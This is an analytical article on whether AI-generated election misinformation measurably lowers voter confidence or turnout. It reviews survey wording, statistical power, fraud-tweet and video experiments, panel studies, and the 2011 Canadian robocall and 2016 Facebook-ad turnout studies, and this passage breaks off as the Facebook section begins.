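# Does AI-Generated Election Misinformation Measurably Change Voter Confidence?

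## What voter confidence is and how a change in it is measured

AI-generated election misinformation is false or misleading material about an election that an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced or delivered. Examples include a cloned voice on a phone call, a fabricated video of a poll worker, and a chatbot's wrong answer about a registration deadline. Election officials and researchers worry that such material will persuade people that the count is rigged or keep them from voting. Most of the evidence on the effects of election falsehoods comes from claims that people wrote. Very few studies have shown voters an AI-delivered falsehood and then measured their trust in elections. Much of the answer therefore has to come from combining research on false election claims with research on AI as a messenger.

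Studies in this field measure four different outcomes that commentators often confuse: belief in a particular claim, confidence in elections, stated intention to vote, and turnout. Turnout is the share of eligible or registered people who voted, according to official records.

### The survey questions

Voter confidence is a person's belief that votes are cast and counted fairly and accurately. Researchers measure it with survey questions. *Voter confidence*, a 2021 explainer from the MIT Election Data and Science Lab, gives the usual wording, taken from a large national survey in 2020. Respondents said how confident they were that their own vote would count as they intended, and then how confident they were about votes in their county, their state and nationwide. They could answer very confident, somewhat confident, not too confident, not at all confident, or don't know.

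Voters are less confident about votes cast farther from them. Before the 2020 election, 38% of respondents were very confident about their own vote, 35% about their county's votes, 29% about their state's and 15% about the nation's. Pollsters often combine "very" and "somewhat" confident, which raises every figure, but confidence still declines with distance. *How We Voted in 2024* (Stewart, 2025) reports that in a survey of 10,200 registered voters, 96% were confident about their own vote, 93% about their city or county, 89% about their state and 83% about the country. Scholars have treated these as separate dimensions of confidence since at least 2007, according to the working paper *Racial Subgroup Trust in Elections*.

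Question wording also affects the level of confidence measured, sometimes by more than any event does. Just before the 2016 election, the polling firm Gallup found that 69% of respondents were confident that votes across the country would be accurately cast and counted, but only 30% had confidence in the "honesty of elections". In October 2026, ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident* (2026) put the share of registered voters who were confident of an accurate midterm count at 72%. AP's *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026) reports a poll that month by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that put it at 45%. The answer scale probably accounts for most of the difference, because AP-NORC counted only people with "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence, a higher bar than being somewhat confident. Two poll results can therefore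 show a change in confidence only if both polls used the same question and answer options.

### Beliefs, democratic values and turnout

Someone can accept a fraud claim and still trust the count. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Republicans think there will be enough voter fraud* (2026) found in late October 2026 that most Republicans expected enough fraud to decide control of Congress. Yet in the ABC News poll of the same month, 68% of Republicans were confident of an accurate count. The samples differ, but if both figures are near the truth, at least a third of Republicans held both views. A voter may believe that ineligible people cast ballots and also that officials correctly count whatever ballots arrive. An experiment that raises belief in a fraud story therefore does not by itself show a loss of confidence.

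Support for democracy is also distinct from voter confidence. AP interviewed a 50-year-old Illinois Democrat whose trust in election results was at its "all-time low" but who still meant to vote because he considered voting the foundation of the country. An independent in South Carolina also still planned to vote, but in person because he no longer trusted the mail with his ballot.

In 2021 the MIT lab concluded from existing research that any causal link between confidence and turnout is weak. States United's *When Americans Trust Elections, They Are More Likely To Vote* makes a stronger case for one. States United, an American organisation that works with state officials on election protection, surveyed 1,550 adults in October 2024 and later found 1,140 of them in a commercial voter file, which records who voted. People who had been more confident about the counting of their own vote were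 more likely to have voted. The organisation estimated that turnout would have been 3.7 percentage points higher if every American had felt the highest level of confidence, or 3.0 points higher after adjusting for party, ideology, gender, race, age, income, education and interest in politics.

However, habitual voters may be more trusting, and the estimate does not adjust for past voting. The hypothetical change is also very large, since it moves even people with no confidence to the top of the scale. If that raises turnout by three points, a false claim that lowers some people's confidence by a fraction of a step would have a far smaller effect on turnout through confidence.

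### False voting instructions and fraud claims

A false procedural claim is a false statement about how officials run an election, either a false voting instruction or a fraud claim. A false voting instruction misstates when, where or how to vote, or who may vote, such as a text message that gives Wednesday as polling day when the polls open on Tuesday. A fraud claim is an unsupported statement that somebody is faking, stealing or miscounting votes. NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump posted "Does anybody really believe that this 'Election' was honest" days after first accepting his party's losses in the November 2026 midterms.

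A voter who believes a false message that the election is on Wednesday loses their vote without ever doubting the count, so a survey about confidence the following week might not detect this harm. A fraud claim doesn't mislead people about when, where or how to vote. It lowers turnout only if people who trust the count less decide not to bother voting, and it could just as well lead some of them to vote in order to outnumber the supposed cheats.

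False claims about when to vote can also affect confidence. The MIT Election Data and Science Lab reports that voters who run into problems at polling places tend to be less confident, so a person who is told the wrong day and finds the polling station shut may well become suspicious. But a study of these claims cannot replace a study of claims that an election is unfair, and a finding about turnout does not show whether trust changed.

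### Experiments and observational studies

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups, show each group different material (tweets, in one 2018 experiment), and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in party, age, prior suspicion and even traits the researchers did not think to ask about. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the material must have caused the difference.

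The weakness of these experiments is that they bear little resemblance to ordinary life. Participants read material that many of them would otherwise have scrolled past or never seen. Researchers who ask their questions minutes later cannot tell a lasting change from a passing one. They usually record answers to questions and only rarely votes. The comparison group has also already lived through years of fraud claims from politicians. If those claims have changed its members' confidence about as much as they can, one more will appear to have little effect in the experiment, even if the claims together did damage.

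In an observational study, researchers compare people or places without assigning who encounters a claim. Such a study can cover real claims, months of exposure and official turnout records. But it is hard to separate the effect of a claim from existing differences between the people who encounter it and those who don't. People who read stories about stolen elections may distrust the count because of the stories, or they may read the stories because they already distrust the count. Researchers can adjust statistically only for the differences they have data on.

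A panel survey interviews the same people twice, which removes the effect of fixed differences between people. But researchers still can't separate the effects of everything that happened between the two interviews. This seriously limits what polls taken before and after the 2026 midterms can show about the effect of AI fakes.

### Standard deviations and the smallest effect a study can find

Studies may measure confidence on different scales, such as 1 to 4 or 0 to 100. To compare their results, researchers divide the change in the average answer by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers spread. Suppose a scale runs from 1 ("not at all confident") to 4 ("very confident") and the SD is one point. A fraud claim that lowers the average by 0.15 points then has an effect of 0.15 SD. The average would fall by the same amount if 15 out of every 100 people moved down one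 point and the rest gave the same answer as before.

If answers follow a bell-shaped curve, a fall of 0.15 SD would move the middle respondent, ranked by confidence, from the 50th percentile to about the 44th percentile of the original distribution. Similarly, a group in which 50% counted as confident would drop to about 44%. The drop is fewer percentage points when most of the group starts out confident, so a group at 90% would fall to about 87%.

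Whether a study could notice such a fall depends on its size. Two random groups always differ a little by luck. With n people in each of two equal groups, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of that accidental gap, is √(2/n) SD. By convention, researchers want a real effect to pass the 5% test of statistical significance four times out of five. For that the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the four-in-five chance. The smallest true effect that a study would usually find, its minimum detectable effect, is therefore roughly

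2.8 × √(2/n) SD.

For two groups of 1,070 people, √(2/1,070) is 0.043, and 2.8 times that is 0.12 SD, or about six percentage points for a group that starts near 50%. An experiment of this size would usually detect a fall of 0.15 SD but miss one of 0.05 SD, so a finding of "no significant effect" doesn't rule out small effects.

Halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many participants. Subgroup effects are harder to detect because the samples are smaller. If a third of the participants are Republicans, each experimental group has about 357 of them, and the minimum detectable effect among Republicans rises to about 0.21 SD. Researchers can improve precision by asking about confidence both before and after showing the material. When the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones lowers the full-sample minimum from 0.12 SD to about 0.09 SD.

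### How much confidence moves anyway

Much of the change in voter confidence depends on who won. Confidence rises among supporters of the winning side, which is called the winner effect, and usually falls among supporters of the losing side. According to the MIT lab, Republicans were 20 points more confident in their own vote than Democrats after the 2000 and 2004 elections. Democrats became the more confident party in 2008, when Barack Obama won, and Republican confidence recovered in 2016 with Trump's first victory. After Trump lost in 2020, the gap between the parties reached 32 points, the widest up to then. The lab thinks this likely reflects his efforts to cast doubt on the result.

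Individual voters do change their minds about whether elections are fair. Good Authority's *Many Trump supporters now think US elections are fair* draws on a panel survey that followed 6,175 adults across the 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections. Trump's supporters in the panel became much more likely to call elections fair after he won in 2024. In Stewart's surveys, the share of Republicans confident in the national count rose from 22% in 2020 to 88% in 2024, while the share of Democrats fell from 93% to 79%.

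The 2026 midterms, which Democrats won, reversed the pattern. States United's *Survey: After the Midterms, More Americans Are Confident in Our Elections* (2026) describes a panel of 1,222 Americans whom the organisation and the polling firm YouGov interviewed in the last week of October and again between 7 and 16 November. The share of Democrats who were completely or fairly confident that American elections are "free, fair, and secure" rose from 56% to 73%. Among all respondents it rose from 47% to 54%. That question is broader than one about the count, but confidence in the nationwide count also rose by 8 points, and confidence in one's own vote rose from 74% to 80%. Among Republicans, the share with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%.

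Victory probably does not fully explain the Democrats' 17 points. NPR notes that many Democrats had feared federal interference at the polls, which did not happen. Because they felt that relief in the same week that they won, a panel survey cannot separate the two effects.

Confidence also changes before election results are known. AP-NORC found that the share of Democratic registered voters with high confidence in an accurate midterm count fell from 75% in 2022 to 55% in October 2026, while the Republican share rose from 26% to 38%. The Pew Research Center found a similar drop in Democratic voters' confidence that officials would count mail ballots as voters intended. In early October, 64% were confident, down from 88% in 2022, compared with 42% of Republican voters in the October poll, according to Pew's press release, published by San Bernardino American News as *Public Confidence in U.S.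 Elections* (2026). Only 52% of all voters thought election systems were safe from hacking and other technological threats.

Six weeks later, few Democrats still had doubts. *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026) reports that 94% of Democratic House voters were confident in the count of mail ballots, compared with 44% of Republican House voters. Pew polled registered voters in October and, in November, people who said they had voted, so the groups differ, but that difference can hardly explain a 30-point change.

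The table shows some of these swings in standard deviations. The conversions are approximate and assume that confidence follows a bell-shaped curve, with a fixed cut-off above which a person counts as confident.

| Group and question | Before | After | Size in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, national count, 2020 to 2024 (Stewart) | 22% | 88% | 1.9 |
| Democrats, mail count, 2022 to October 2026 (Pew) | 88% | 64% | 0.8 |
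| Democrats, midterm count, 2022 to October 2026 (AP-NORC) | 75% | 55% | 0.5 |
| Democrats, free and fair elections, before and after the 2026 midterms (States United) | 56% | 73% | 0.5 |
| All respondents, same panel (States United) | 47% | 54% | 0.2 |

A fall of 0.15 SD after a single message would be about a third of the midterms' effect on Democrats' confidence, and nearly as large as the shift in the public as a whole. That would be a large effect for one post or phone call, but it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary political swings. Thad Kousser, who co-directs an election research centre at the University of California San Diego, told NPR that a party's trust would ideally rise or fall by about 10 points when it wins or loses. Republicans' trust changed by about 30 points between 2024 and 2026.

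### From one person to an electorate

An experiment estimates what a claim does to the people who see it. For a whole electorate, a second number comes in:

effect on the electorate = share exposed × average effect on those exposed.

If a fabricated video lowers confidence by 0.15 SD among its viewers and one voter in ten sees it, average confidence in the electorate falls by 0.015 SD, or about half a percentage point on a typical poll question. By the formula above, a study would need about 70,000 people in each of two groups to detect that difference. An ordinary national poll is far too small to detect it, so steady poll numbers after a wave of fakes are weak evidence that the fakes had no effect on the people who saw them.

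AI could change how many people encounter a false claim or how much the claim affects each of them. Cheap text, voices and video might put false claims in front of more people, or target chosen people in their own language. A chatbot that answers objections might change each person's confidence more than a static post does. AI might also do neither, if the extra material goes mostly to people who already believe it or if voters discount what they suspect a machine made. The average effect has to be estimated for the people who actually encounter the claim, who may differ a good deal from the volunteers in an experiment.

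The same calculation works for turnout, where a small product can still matter locally. If a false polling date reaches 5,000 people in one county and keeps 2% of them from voting, the county loses 100 votes, too few to show up in the national turnout figure.

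## Survey experiments on claims of voter fraud, 2018 and 2024

An experiment can estimate one of the two numbers in that calculation, the average effect of a claim on the people who see it. *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) estimated this effect for real tweets in which American politicians alleged fraud. People wrote all of these tweets, so the study provides a baseline for judging AI-made claims but doesn't test them.

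### Fraud tweets after the 2018 midterms

In November 2018, before officials had finished counting the midterm votes, several prominent Republicans alleged fraud without evidence. They included President Trump, Florida's governor Rick Scott, and Senators Lindsey Graham and Marco Rubio. Between 14 December and 3 January, YouGov surveyed 4,283 Americans online for the researchers. A random draw decided which tweets each of them saw:

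- tweets that had nothing to do with politics (the comparison group)
- four tweets alleging fraud, from a set of eight
- all eight fraud tweets
- four fraud tweets and four tweets from the Associated Press, PBS NewsHour and the *New York Times* that rebutted such claims

Participants then answered up to seven questions. Four were about the recent election: whether everybody entitled to vote had managed to cast a ballot, whether officials had counted the respondent's own vote accurately (asked only of people who said they had voted), whether officials had run the count fairly, and whether the system had worked despite its problems. The other three were about American elections in general: how much the respondent trusted them, how secure ballots were from tampering, and how often voting machines counted accurately. People who expressed confidence in elections on one question tended to do so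 on the others, so the researchers combined the answers into a single score with a standard deviation of 1.

Seeing four tweets alleging voter fraud lowered the confidence score by 0.147 SD, and seeing eight lowered it by 0.168 SD (p < 0.005 for both). People who saw four of these tweets and four fact-checks scored 0.092 SD below the comparison group.

The combined score is a little broader than voter confidence because it includes a question about whether eligible people managed to vote, which concerns access rather than counting. Scores on that question fell the most, by about 0.21 SD after four tweets. But scores on the two questions about counting also fell, by about 0.15 SD each, so the result doesn't depend on the access question.

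The second set of four tweets lowered the score by only another 0.021 SD. If every tweet had had the same effect, eight would have lowered it by almost 0.3 SD, and the data rule out a drop that large in the full sample.

None of the groups differed significantly from the comparison group on the question about ballots and tampering. Berlinski and colleagues point out that the tweets did not challenge ballot security. People may therefore have reacted to the specific accusations rather than losing confidence in every aspect of elections. However, the estimate for both doses was a fall of about 0.08 SD, which narrowly missed significance, so a smaller effect on this question is more likely than none.

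The researchers also asked participants how important it was to live in a democracy, and what they thought of rule by a strong leader, by experts, by the army or by a democratic system. The fraud tweets did not detectably change their answers. This null result is more informative than the one on ballot security, because the researchers could rule out effects larger than about 0.11 SD.

### How much the fact-checks helped

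Berlinski and colleagues concluded that the fact-checks did not measurably reduce the damage, which is much weaker than finding that fact-checks do nothing. People who saw them scored 0.055 SD higher than people who saw four fraud tweets alone, which would mean that the fact-checks undid more than a third of the 0.147 SD loss of confidence. The standard error was 0.043 SD, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to +0.14 SD, a range that includes both a slightly harmful effect and a reversal of nearly all the loss.

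The experiment was too small to distinguish between these possibilities. In simulations the researchers ran afterwards, it could reliably detect only effects of 0.11 SD or more. By the formula for the minimum detectable effect, finding a benefit of 0.055 SD would take about 5,200 people per group, roughly five times as many as they had. An experiment of the actual size would miss a true benefit of 0.055 SD about three times in four.

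The fact-checks did improve answers to some of the individual questions. On a four-point scale, they raised answers by 0.12 points, a significant difference, on whether everyone entitled to vote had been able to do so, and by 0.09 points on one of the questions about counting. These comparisons were exploratory, and with seven questions, one or two may appear significant by chance.

There is better evidence that the fact-checks did not fully undo the damage, since the group that saw them still scored significantly below the comparison group, though the remaining harm could have been as small as 0.01 SD. Later work by Carey, Fogarty and colleagues is more encouraging about corrections in general. Messages from other sources and advance warnings raised confidence.

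### Who lost confidence

Eight tweets claiming voter fraud lowered Republicans' confidence by 0.27 SD. A fall of that size would take a group from 50% confident to about 39%. Among people who approved of Trump, confidence fell by 0.34 SD. The table gives the change in SD for each party, counting people who lean towards a party as its supporters. The figures for independents and Democrats are sums of coefficients in the paper's appendix.

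| Group | Four fraud tweets | Eight fraud tweets | Four fraud tweets and four fact-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Republicans | −0.18 | −0.27 | −0.18 |
| Independents | −0.18 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Democrats | −0.09 | −0.02 | +0.02 |

The estimated falls in confidence are about as large among independents as among Republicans and Trump's supporters, the groups that Berlinski and colleagues emphasise. The estimates for independents are less precise because the group is smaller. Democrats, by contrast, barely reacted to the eight tweets, which came from politicians they presumably distrusted.

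The evidence for a party difference is also weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. The researchers had preregistered their analysis, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not later pick whichever comparison came out best. They planned to compare Republicans with everyone else. On that test, the extra fall among Republicans after eight tweets was 0.167 SD, which is not significant. After seeing that independents and Democrats had reacted differently, they separated the two groups and found a significant gap of 0.252 SD between Republicans and Democrats. They disclose the change, but a comparison chosen after seeing the data deserves less trust.

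The experiment could reliably detect only party differences of about 0.25 SD or more. With four tweets, the estimated gap between Republicans and Democrats was 0.10 SD, so its lack of statistical significance is not evidence that the parties reacted alike.

The researchers filed the preregistration on 20 February 2019, seven weeks after the last interview but a week before YouGov gave them the data on 27 February, as YouGov confirmed in a letter. Filing after the interviews would normally defeat the purpose of preregistration, but the researchers made their plan before they could see any answers, so the late date does little to weaken the results.

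### Loyalty or belief

A Republican who has just read Trump's accusations might answer "not too confident" to take his side, without changing their mind about the count. Survey researchers call this expressive responding. Berlinski and colleagues acknowledge that it could affect their results and suggest that future studies use measures with more at stake, such as willingness to pay extra tax for election security.

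Lyons and Workman (2022), in *Explicit voter fraud conspiracy cues increase belief among co-partisans*, provide some evidence against loyalty as the whole explanation. In November 2021 they gave 2,111 Americans a made-up local news article. In some versions, a Republican or Democratic state politician alleged that the other party had programmed voting machines to switch votes. People believed the accusation more readily if it came from their own side. Among Democrats, average agreement that Republicans had rigged machines rose from 1.90 to 2.59. But confidence in elections fell in both parties, whichever party made the accusation. Democrats have no partisan reason to report less confidence after reading a Republican's attack on their own party.

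In the same experiment, the accusations did not change how willing people were to donate money towards election security, which is close to the kind of test Berlinski and colleagues proposed. This gives some support to the opposite view, because the new doubts may have been shallow. But people who think the machines are rigged may also see little point in paying to secure them, so the result is hard to interpret.

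Loyalty probably inflates the estimates for Trump's supporters, and I see no way to say by how much.

 It does not explain why independents lost as much confidence in 2018, or why people in 2021 reacted to accusations against their own party.

The 2021 articles also show that an accuser does not have to be famous. Berlinski and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Albertson and Guiler in which people became less confident after reading that "experts" thought the 2016 election was vulnerable to manipulation and fraud. Someone using AI to write an article could invent an official or an expert as easily as the researchers did.

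### Fraud and security videos before the 2024 election

All of these researchers measured confidence within minutes. In *Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections*, Boudreau, Gaudette, Seth Hill, Thad Kousser and colleagues surveyed their participants again a week later. They ran the experiment shortly before the 2024 presidential election. One group watched Trump alleging voter fraud, and another watched a video about election security from the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that supports election officials. A third group watched the security video and then Trump, and a comparison group watched something unrelated to elections.

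Trust in the accuracy of the vote fell after the fraud video and rose after the security video. It also rose among people who watched the security video before watching Trump. The researchers repeated their questions a week later and found no evidence of an effect in any group.

Their summary gives the direction of each effect but no sample sizes or estimates. Another article by the same team, *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust* (Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues, 2026), describes a national survey of 4,538 people on 26 and 27 October 2024, with a second wave of 3,551 people between 2 and 4 November. The first wave included another experiment, which the article does not name. The dates fit the fraud-video experiment, so this is probably the same survey.

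If so, and if the four groups were equal in size, each had about 890 people in the second wave. The minimum detectable effect would then be about 0.13 SD, or 0.10 SD after adjusting for earlier answers that correlate at 0.7 with later ones. If the fraud video initially lowered trust by 0.15 SD, as four tweets did in 2018, and the whole effect lasted a week, the researchers would almost certainly have detected it. If only a third of the effect lasted, they would have missed it about two times in three. The null result is therefore evidence against a large lasting effect but does not rule out a small one.

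Comparing the groups a week later also cannot show why a difference between them disappeared. People who watched the fraud video may have regained their trust, or the comparison group may have lost some of its own after hearing similar claims elsewhere. There were plenty of such claims in the last week of the campaign. On 31 October, according to Good Authority, Trump posted "We caught them CHEATING BIG in Pennsylvania."

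The security video seems to have worked better than the 2018 fact-checks, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. The security message was a video from a government agency, shown before the fraud claim, while the fact-checks were a set of tweets from news organisations, shown after it. No group in 2024 watched the videos in the reverse order.

### Repeated claims in 2016 and 2020

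Voters in 2016 heard far more fraud claims than any experiment has shown its participants. Trump told them for months that the election was "rigged". *It's Largely a Rigged System* (Sinclair, Smith and Tucker, 2018) uses a national panel whose members rated their confidence in the vote count on a scale of 1 to 4 in October 2014, in October 2016 and three times after the election. In October 2016, Trump voters were on average about as confident as they had been two years earlier, while Clinton voters had become more confident.

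After Trump won, his voters' confidence rose and Clinton voters' confidence fell. The gain was concentrated among Trump voters with less education. Sinclair and colleagues estimated a rise of about three-quarters of a point among those with only a high school education and no detectable change among those with postgraduate education. Berlinski and colleagues summarise a separate panel study by Morris Levy, which also found that Trump supporters became more confident after the election. They also became less likely to believe that illegal voting had occurred, while Clinton's voters showed no change.

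The winner effect was much larger than the effect of any fraud message in the experiments. Democracy Fund's *Competent Poll Workers Bolstered Voters' Confidence in 2016* reports that, in a survey of 1,000 Americans, the share of Trump supporters confident about their own vote rose from 65.9% before the election to 93.2% after it. On the bell-curve assumption, that rise is about 1.1 SD, or seven times the fall that four fraud tweets caused in 2018.

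These panels do not rule out an effect of Trump's claims, because they include no group of voters who never heard them. Without the claims, Trump voters might have gained confidence before the election, as Clinton voters did. But Clinton voters may have gained confidence because Trump was attacking the system. If so, their gain is a poor guide to how his own voters' confidence would have changed without the claims.

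An experiment in October 2020 supports the idea of a reaction among opponents. *Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms* (Clayton, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports on 2,151 people surveyed through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw 20 of Trump's tweets in each of two surveys, several days apart. For a third of them, ten of the 20 tweets attacked the integrity of elections. The researchers measured trust in both surveys and in a final one without tweets.

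Averaged over all three surveys, the attacks changed trust by −0.001 SD, which is as close to nothing as such an experiment can get. But trust fell by 0.24 SD among people who approved of Trump and rose by 0.11 SD among those who did not. Approvers made up 31.6% of the sample, so the two effects cancelled out almost exactly:

0.316 × (−0.24) + 0.684 × 0.11 ≈ 0.

In an electorate with equal numbers of approvers and disapprovers, the same effects would lower average trust by 0.065 SD. The gap between the parties can therefore grow while the national average stays steady. The 2016 results fit this pattern only partly, because trust rose among Clinton voters but did not fall among Trump voters.

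### One exposure and years of repetition

An effect that fades quickly can still matter if new claims keep arriving. Suppose that each week's claims lower a person's confidence by *d*, and that a share *r* of any existing loss survives to the following week. After many weeks the total loss settles at

*d* ÷ (1 − *r*).

If *d* is 0.15 SD and half of the loss remains after each week, confidence ends up 0.30 SD lower. If almost none remains, the loss stays near 0.15 SD while the claims continue and disappears soon after they stop.

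This calculation assumes that the hundredth claim has as much effect as the first, and the experiments give reason to doubt that. In 2018, showing people eight tweets instead of four made little difference overall. Among people who approved of Trump, it lowered confidence by a further 0.13 SD, but that comparison was exploratory. Clayton and colleagues found tentative signs that people's emotional reactions weakened as they saw more of Trump's attacks. Two sessions of tweets in 2020 also had no larger effect on his supporters than one session in 2018, although the samples and questions differed.

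Even one exposure may have less effect outside a survey than these estimates suggest, as happened with messages meant to build trust. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* reports that a 2024 campaign among conservative voters in Texas did not change their general confidence in elections, although similar messages had produced large gains in survey experiments.

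Polls taken after years of fraud claims show very low trust in elections among Trump's supporters. In the panel that Good Authority describes, 31% of them agreed before the 2022 midterms that American elections were fair, and 28% agreed shortly before the 2024 election. The figure rose to 55% after Trump won, but only 11% agreed strongly, compared with 37% of Kamala Harris's supporters. Caroline Soler and Brian Schaffner, who analysed the panel, think years of "stop the steal" messages may have done lasting damage.

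That is plausible, but the panel began in 2020 and so has no measurement from before Trump's earlier claims. Republicans' trust in the electoral process has been low since 2008, according to *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026). Losing in 2020 would also have lowered it even if Trump had not disputed the result. In the MIT lab's figures, the gap between the parties was 12 points wider after 2020 than after 2000 and 2004. If the earlier gap is what a defeat normally produces, Trump's campaign against the result might account for the difference. But the parties, the voting methods and the level of polarisation had all changed by 2020, so this is only a rough guess at the size of the effect.

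Belief in fraud, as opposed to low confidence, has lasted longer than the one-week result from 2024 suggests. In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues tracked this belief in six surveys between August 2020 and January 2023. Trump supporters became more likely to believe in widespread fraud after the 2020 election, and the share who did had fallen only slightly by 2022. Yet about half of Americans visited no web pages about election fraud while the researchers were recording their browsing, and most of the rest saw more pages that questioned the claims than pages that did not. The browsing records leave out television, conversation and the text of social media posts, so people may have heard the claims repeated there. If they did not, their beliefs lasted without much repetition, perhaps because accepting the fraud story had become part of supporting Trump.

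## False voting instructions, fraud claims and turnout

A loss of confidence would do more harm if it also kept people from voting. Researchers can't ethically give randomly chosen voters false information about a real election, so almost all the evidence on turnout is observational. They have looked closely at automated phone calls in Canada in 2011, Facebook ads in the United States in 2016, and Donald Trump's fraud claims before two Senate runoffs in Georgia in January 2021. People, not AI systems, made the claims in all three cases. The researchers tracked voters' turnout but did not ask those voters how much they trusted the count, so the studies can show whether false claims are associated with lower turnout, but not whether lost confidence is the reason.

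### Canada, 2011: calls about polling stations

Before Canada's federal election of 2 May 2011, automated calls falsely told some voters that their polling station had moved. Canadians may vote only at the station that has their name on its list, so a wrong address could keep someone from voting. According to Cornwall and Kessler's *Does Misinformation Demobilize the Electorate?* (2012), the callers apparently chose their targets by first asking voters whether they would support the Conservative candidate. Those who said no then received a second call with the false polling location, supposedly from Elections Canada, the independent agency that enforces election law. Some other callers gave no voting instructions. They pretended to be from the Liberal Party and phoned people in the middle of the night, apparently to turn them against the party.

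Nobody knows how many people received these calls. In a poll the following March, 4% of Canadians, or about a million people, strongly agreed that they had received a call meant to confuse them about where to vote. But VoxEU's *Misinformation and elections*, the researchers' summary of their work, reports only 800 formal complaints from recipients. Cornwall and Kessler had to infer exposure from complaints. They counted 27 of Canada's 308 electoral districts as targeted because they were on a list that the Liberals' interim leader released on 26 February 2012, soon after the scandal broke.

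Directly comparing districts is a misleading way to measure the calls' effect on turnout. After adjustment for earlier results, turnout was about one percentage point higher in targeted districts than elsewhere. The callers had probably picked close races, which draw more voters anyway. The average winning margin was 16 points in targeted districts and 23 points in the others.

Cornwall and Kessler got around this problem by comparing polling stations within the same district. An average district has more than 230 of them, some in mostly Conservative neighbourhoods and some in neighbourhoods that favour the opposition. If the calls kept opposition supporters at home, turnout between 2008 and 2011 should have fallen at opposition-leaning stations compared with Conservative-leaning ones nearby. That happened all over Canada, even where nobody complained of calls, so the researchers tested whether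 the gap was wider in the targeted districts. In simplified form, they estimated

turnout in 2011 = district level + *a* × turnout in 2008 + *b* × opposition share + *c* × opposition share (targeted districts only).

The opposition share is the share of a polling station's 2008 vote that went to parties other than the Conservatives. The district level accounts for anything that raised or lowered turnout across a whole district, such as a close race, so *c* measures the extra fall in turnout at opposition-leaning stations in the targeted districts.

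Across 59,373 polling stations, *c* was −0.051. This means that the turnout gap between a polling station with only opposition voters and one with only Conservatives would have widened by 5.1 percentage points more in a targeted district than elsewhere. Opposition parties had won an average of 60% of the vote in the targeted districts, so Cornwall and Kessler multiplied 5.1 by 0.6 and concluded that the calls had lowered turnout there by 3.0 percentage points, or about 2,500 voters in an average district. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,000 to 4,100 voters. Six of the 27 races were decided by fewer than 2,500 votes, though the researchers warn against using an average to question any particular result.

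By multiplying in this way, the researchers assume that the calls did not affect Conservative voters. The model measures only the gap between the two sides, which would widen just as much if the calls did nothing and more Conservatives in those districts voted, for instance because of a better local campaign. Adding the Conservative candidates' spending to the model did not change the estimate, but the researchers concede that they cannot observe every kind of campaigning.

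The table shows what happened to the estimate of 5.1 points when Cornwall and Kessler changed the districts or the year.

| Polling stations in the analysis | Extra fall at opposition stations, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All, with 27 districts counted as targeted | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Close races only | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Only those in or near the 27 districts | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| All, with 77 districts counted as targeted | 0.7 | 1.4 |
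| All, same 27 districts, but for the 2008 election | 6.1 | 3.4 |

The list of 77 districts dates from March 2012, after weeks of news coverage, and Cornwall and Kessler think the later reports are less reliable. If the 50 additional districts had received no calls, including them would shrink the estimate to about 1.8 points (5.1 × 27/77). Their estimate of 0.7 points is compatible with that. But the longer list includes districts where voters described calls that sent them to the wrong polling station. If those reports were accurate, the calls had much less effect there than the main estimate implies.

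The 27 districts already showed a gap at least as wide in 2008 as in 2011, even though only one district had reports of such calls in 2008 and the researchers left it out. The 2008 estimate is imprecise and narrowly misses statistical significance, but turnout among opposition voters in these districts may have been declining for reasons other than the calls.

Cornwall and Kessler's best reply is a simulation. They drew 27 untargeted districts at random, 1,000 times, and found that an unusual gap in 2008 did not make one in 2011 any more likely. That counts against a lasting trend in Canada generally, but the targeted districts were not a random draw, since 23 of the 27 were in Ontario. The estimate from nearby polling stations is more helpful because most of those stations must also have been in Ontario. The gap hardly changed in that estimate.

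In 2013 the Federal Court of Canada ruled on voters' challenge to the results in six districts. It found that someone had used misleading calls to suppress votes, but it let the results stand because the voters had not shown that the calls changed who won. Of the six districts, only Winnipeg South Centre was on Cornwall and Kessler's list of 27, and the other five were in their comparison group. Misclassifying districts in this way would usually make the estimate too small, but it also shows that the list was a poor guide to exposure.

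Even so, a 3-point drop in turnout is a large effect for these calls. Cornwall and Kessler describe an earlier experiment by Barton, who held a mock election for governor on a university campus and gave some participants false information about its timing. Turnout among them was half that of the control group. Turnout in Canada was about 60%, so a call with the same effect would lower a recipient's chance of voting by 30 points. The callers would still have had to reach one in ten registered voters to lower a district's turnout by 3 points.

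But missing a mock election has no consequences, and a Canadian who went to the wrong building could still go to the right one. If the calls stopped only one in ten of the recipients who would otherwise have voted, the callers would have had to reach half the electorate. The lower end of the confidence interval, about 1.2 points, is easier to believe.

### United States, 2016: ads that discouraged voting

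Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) had a much better measure of exposure in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, because they recorded the Facebook ads that individual people saw during the 2016 presidential campaign. About 13,500 American adults used a tool, similar to an ad blocker, that captured the ads on their screens between 28 September and election day. More than 10,000 of them also completed a survey, and two companies matched the participants to state voting records.

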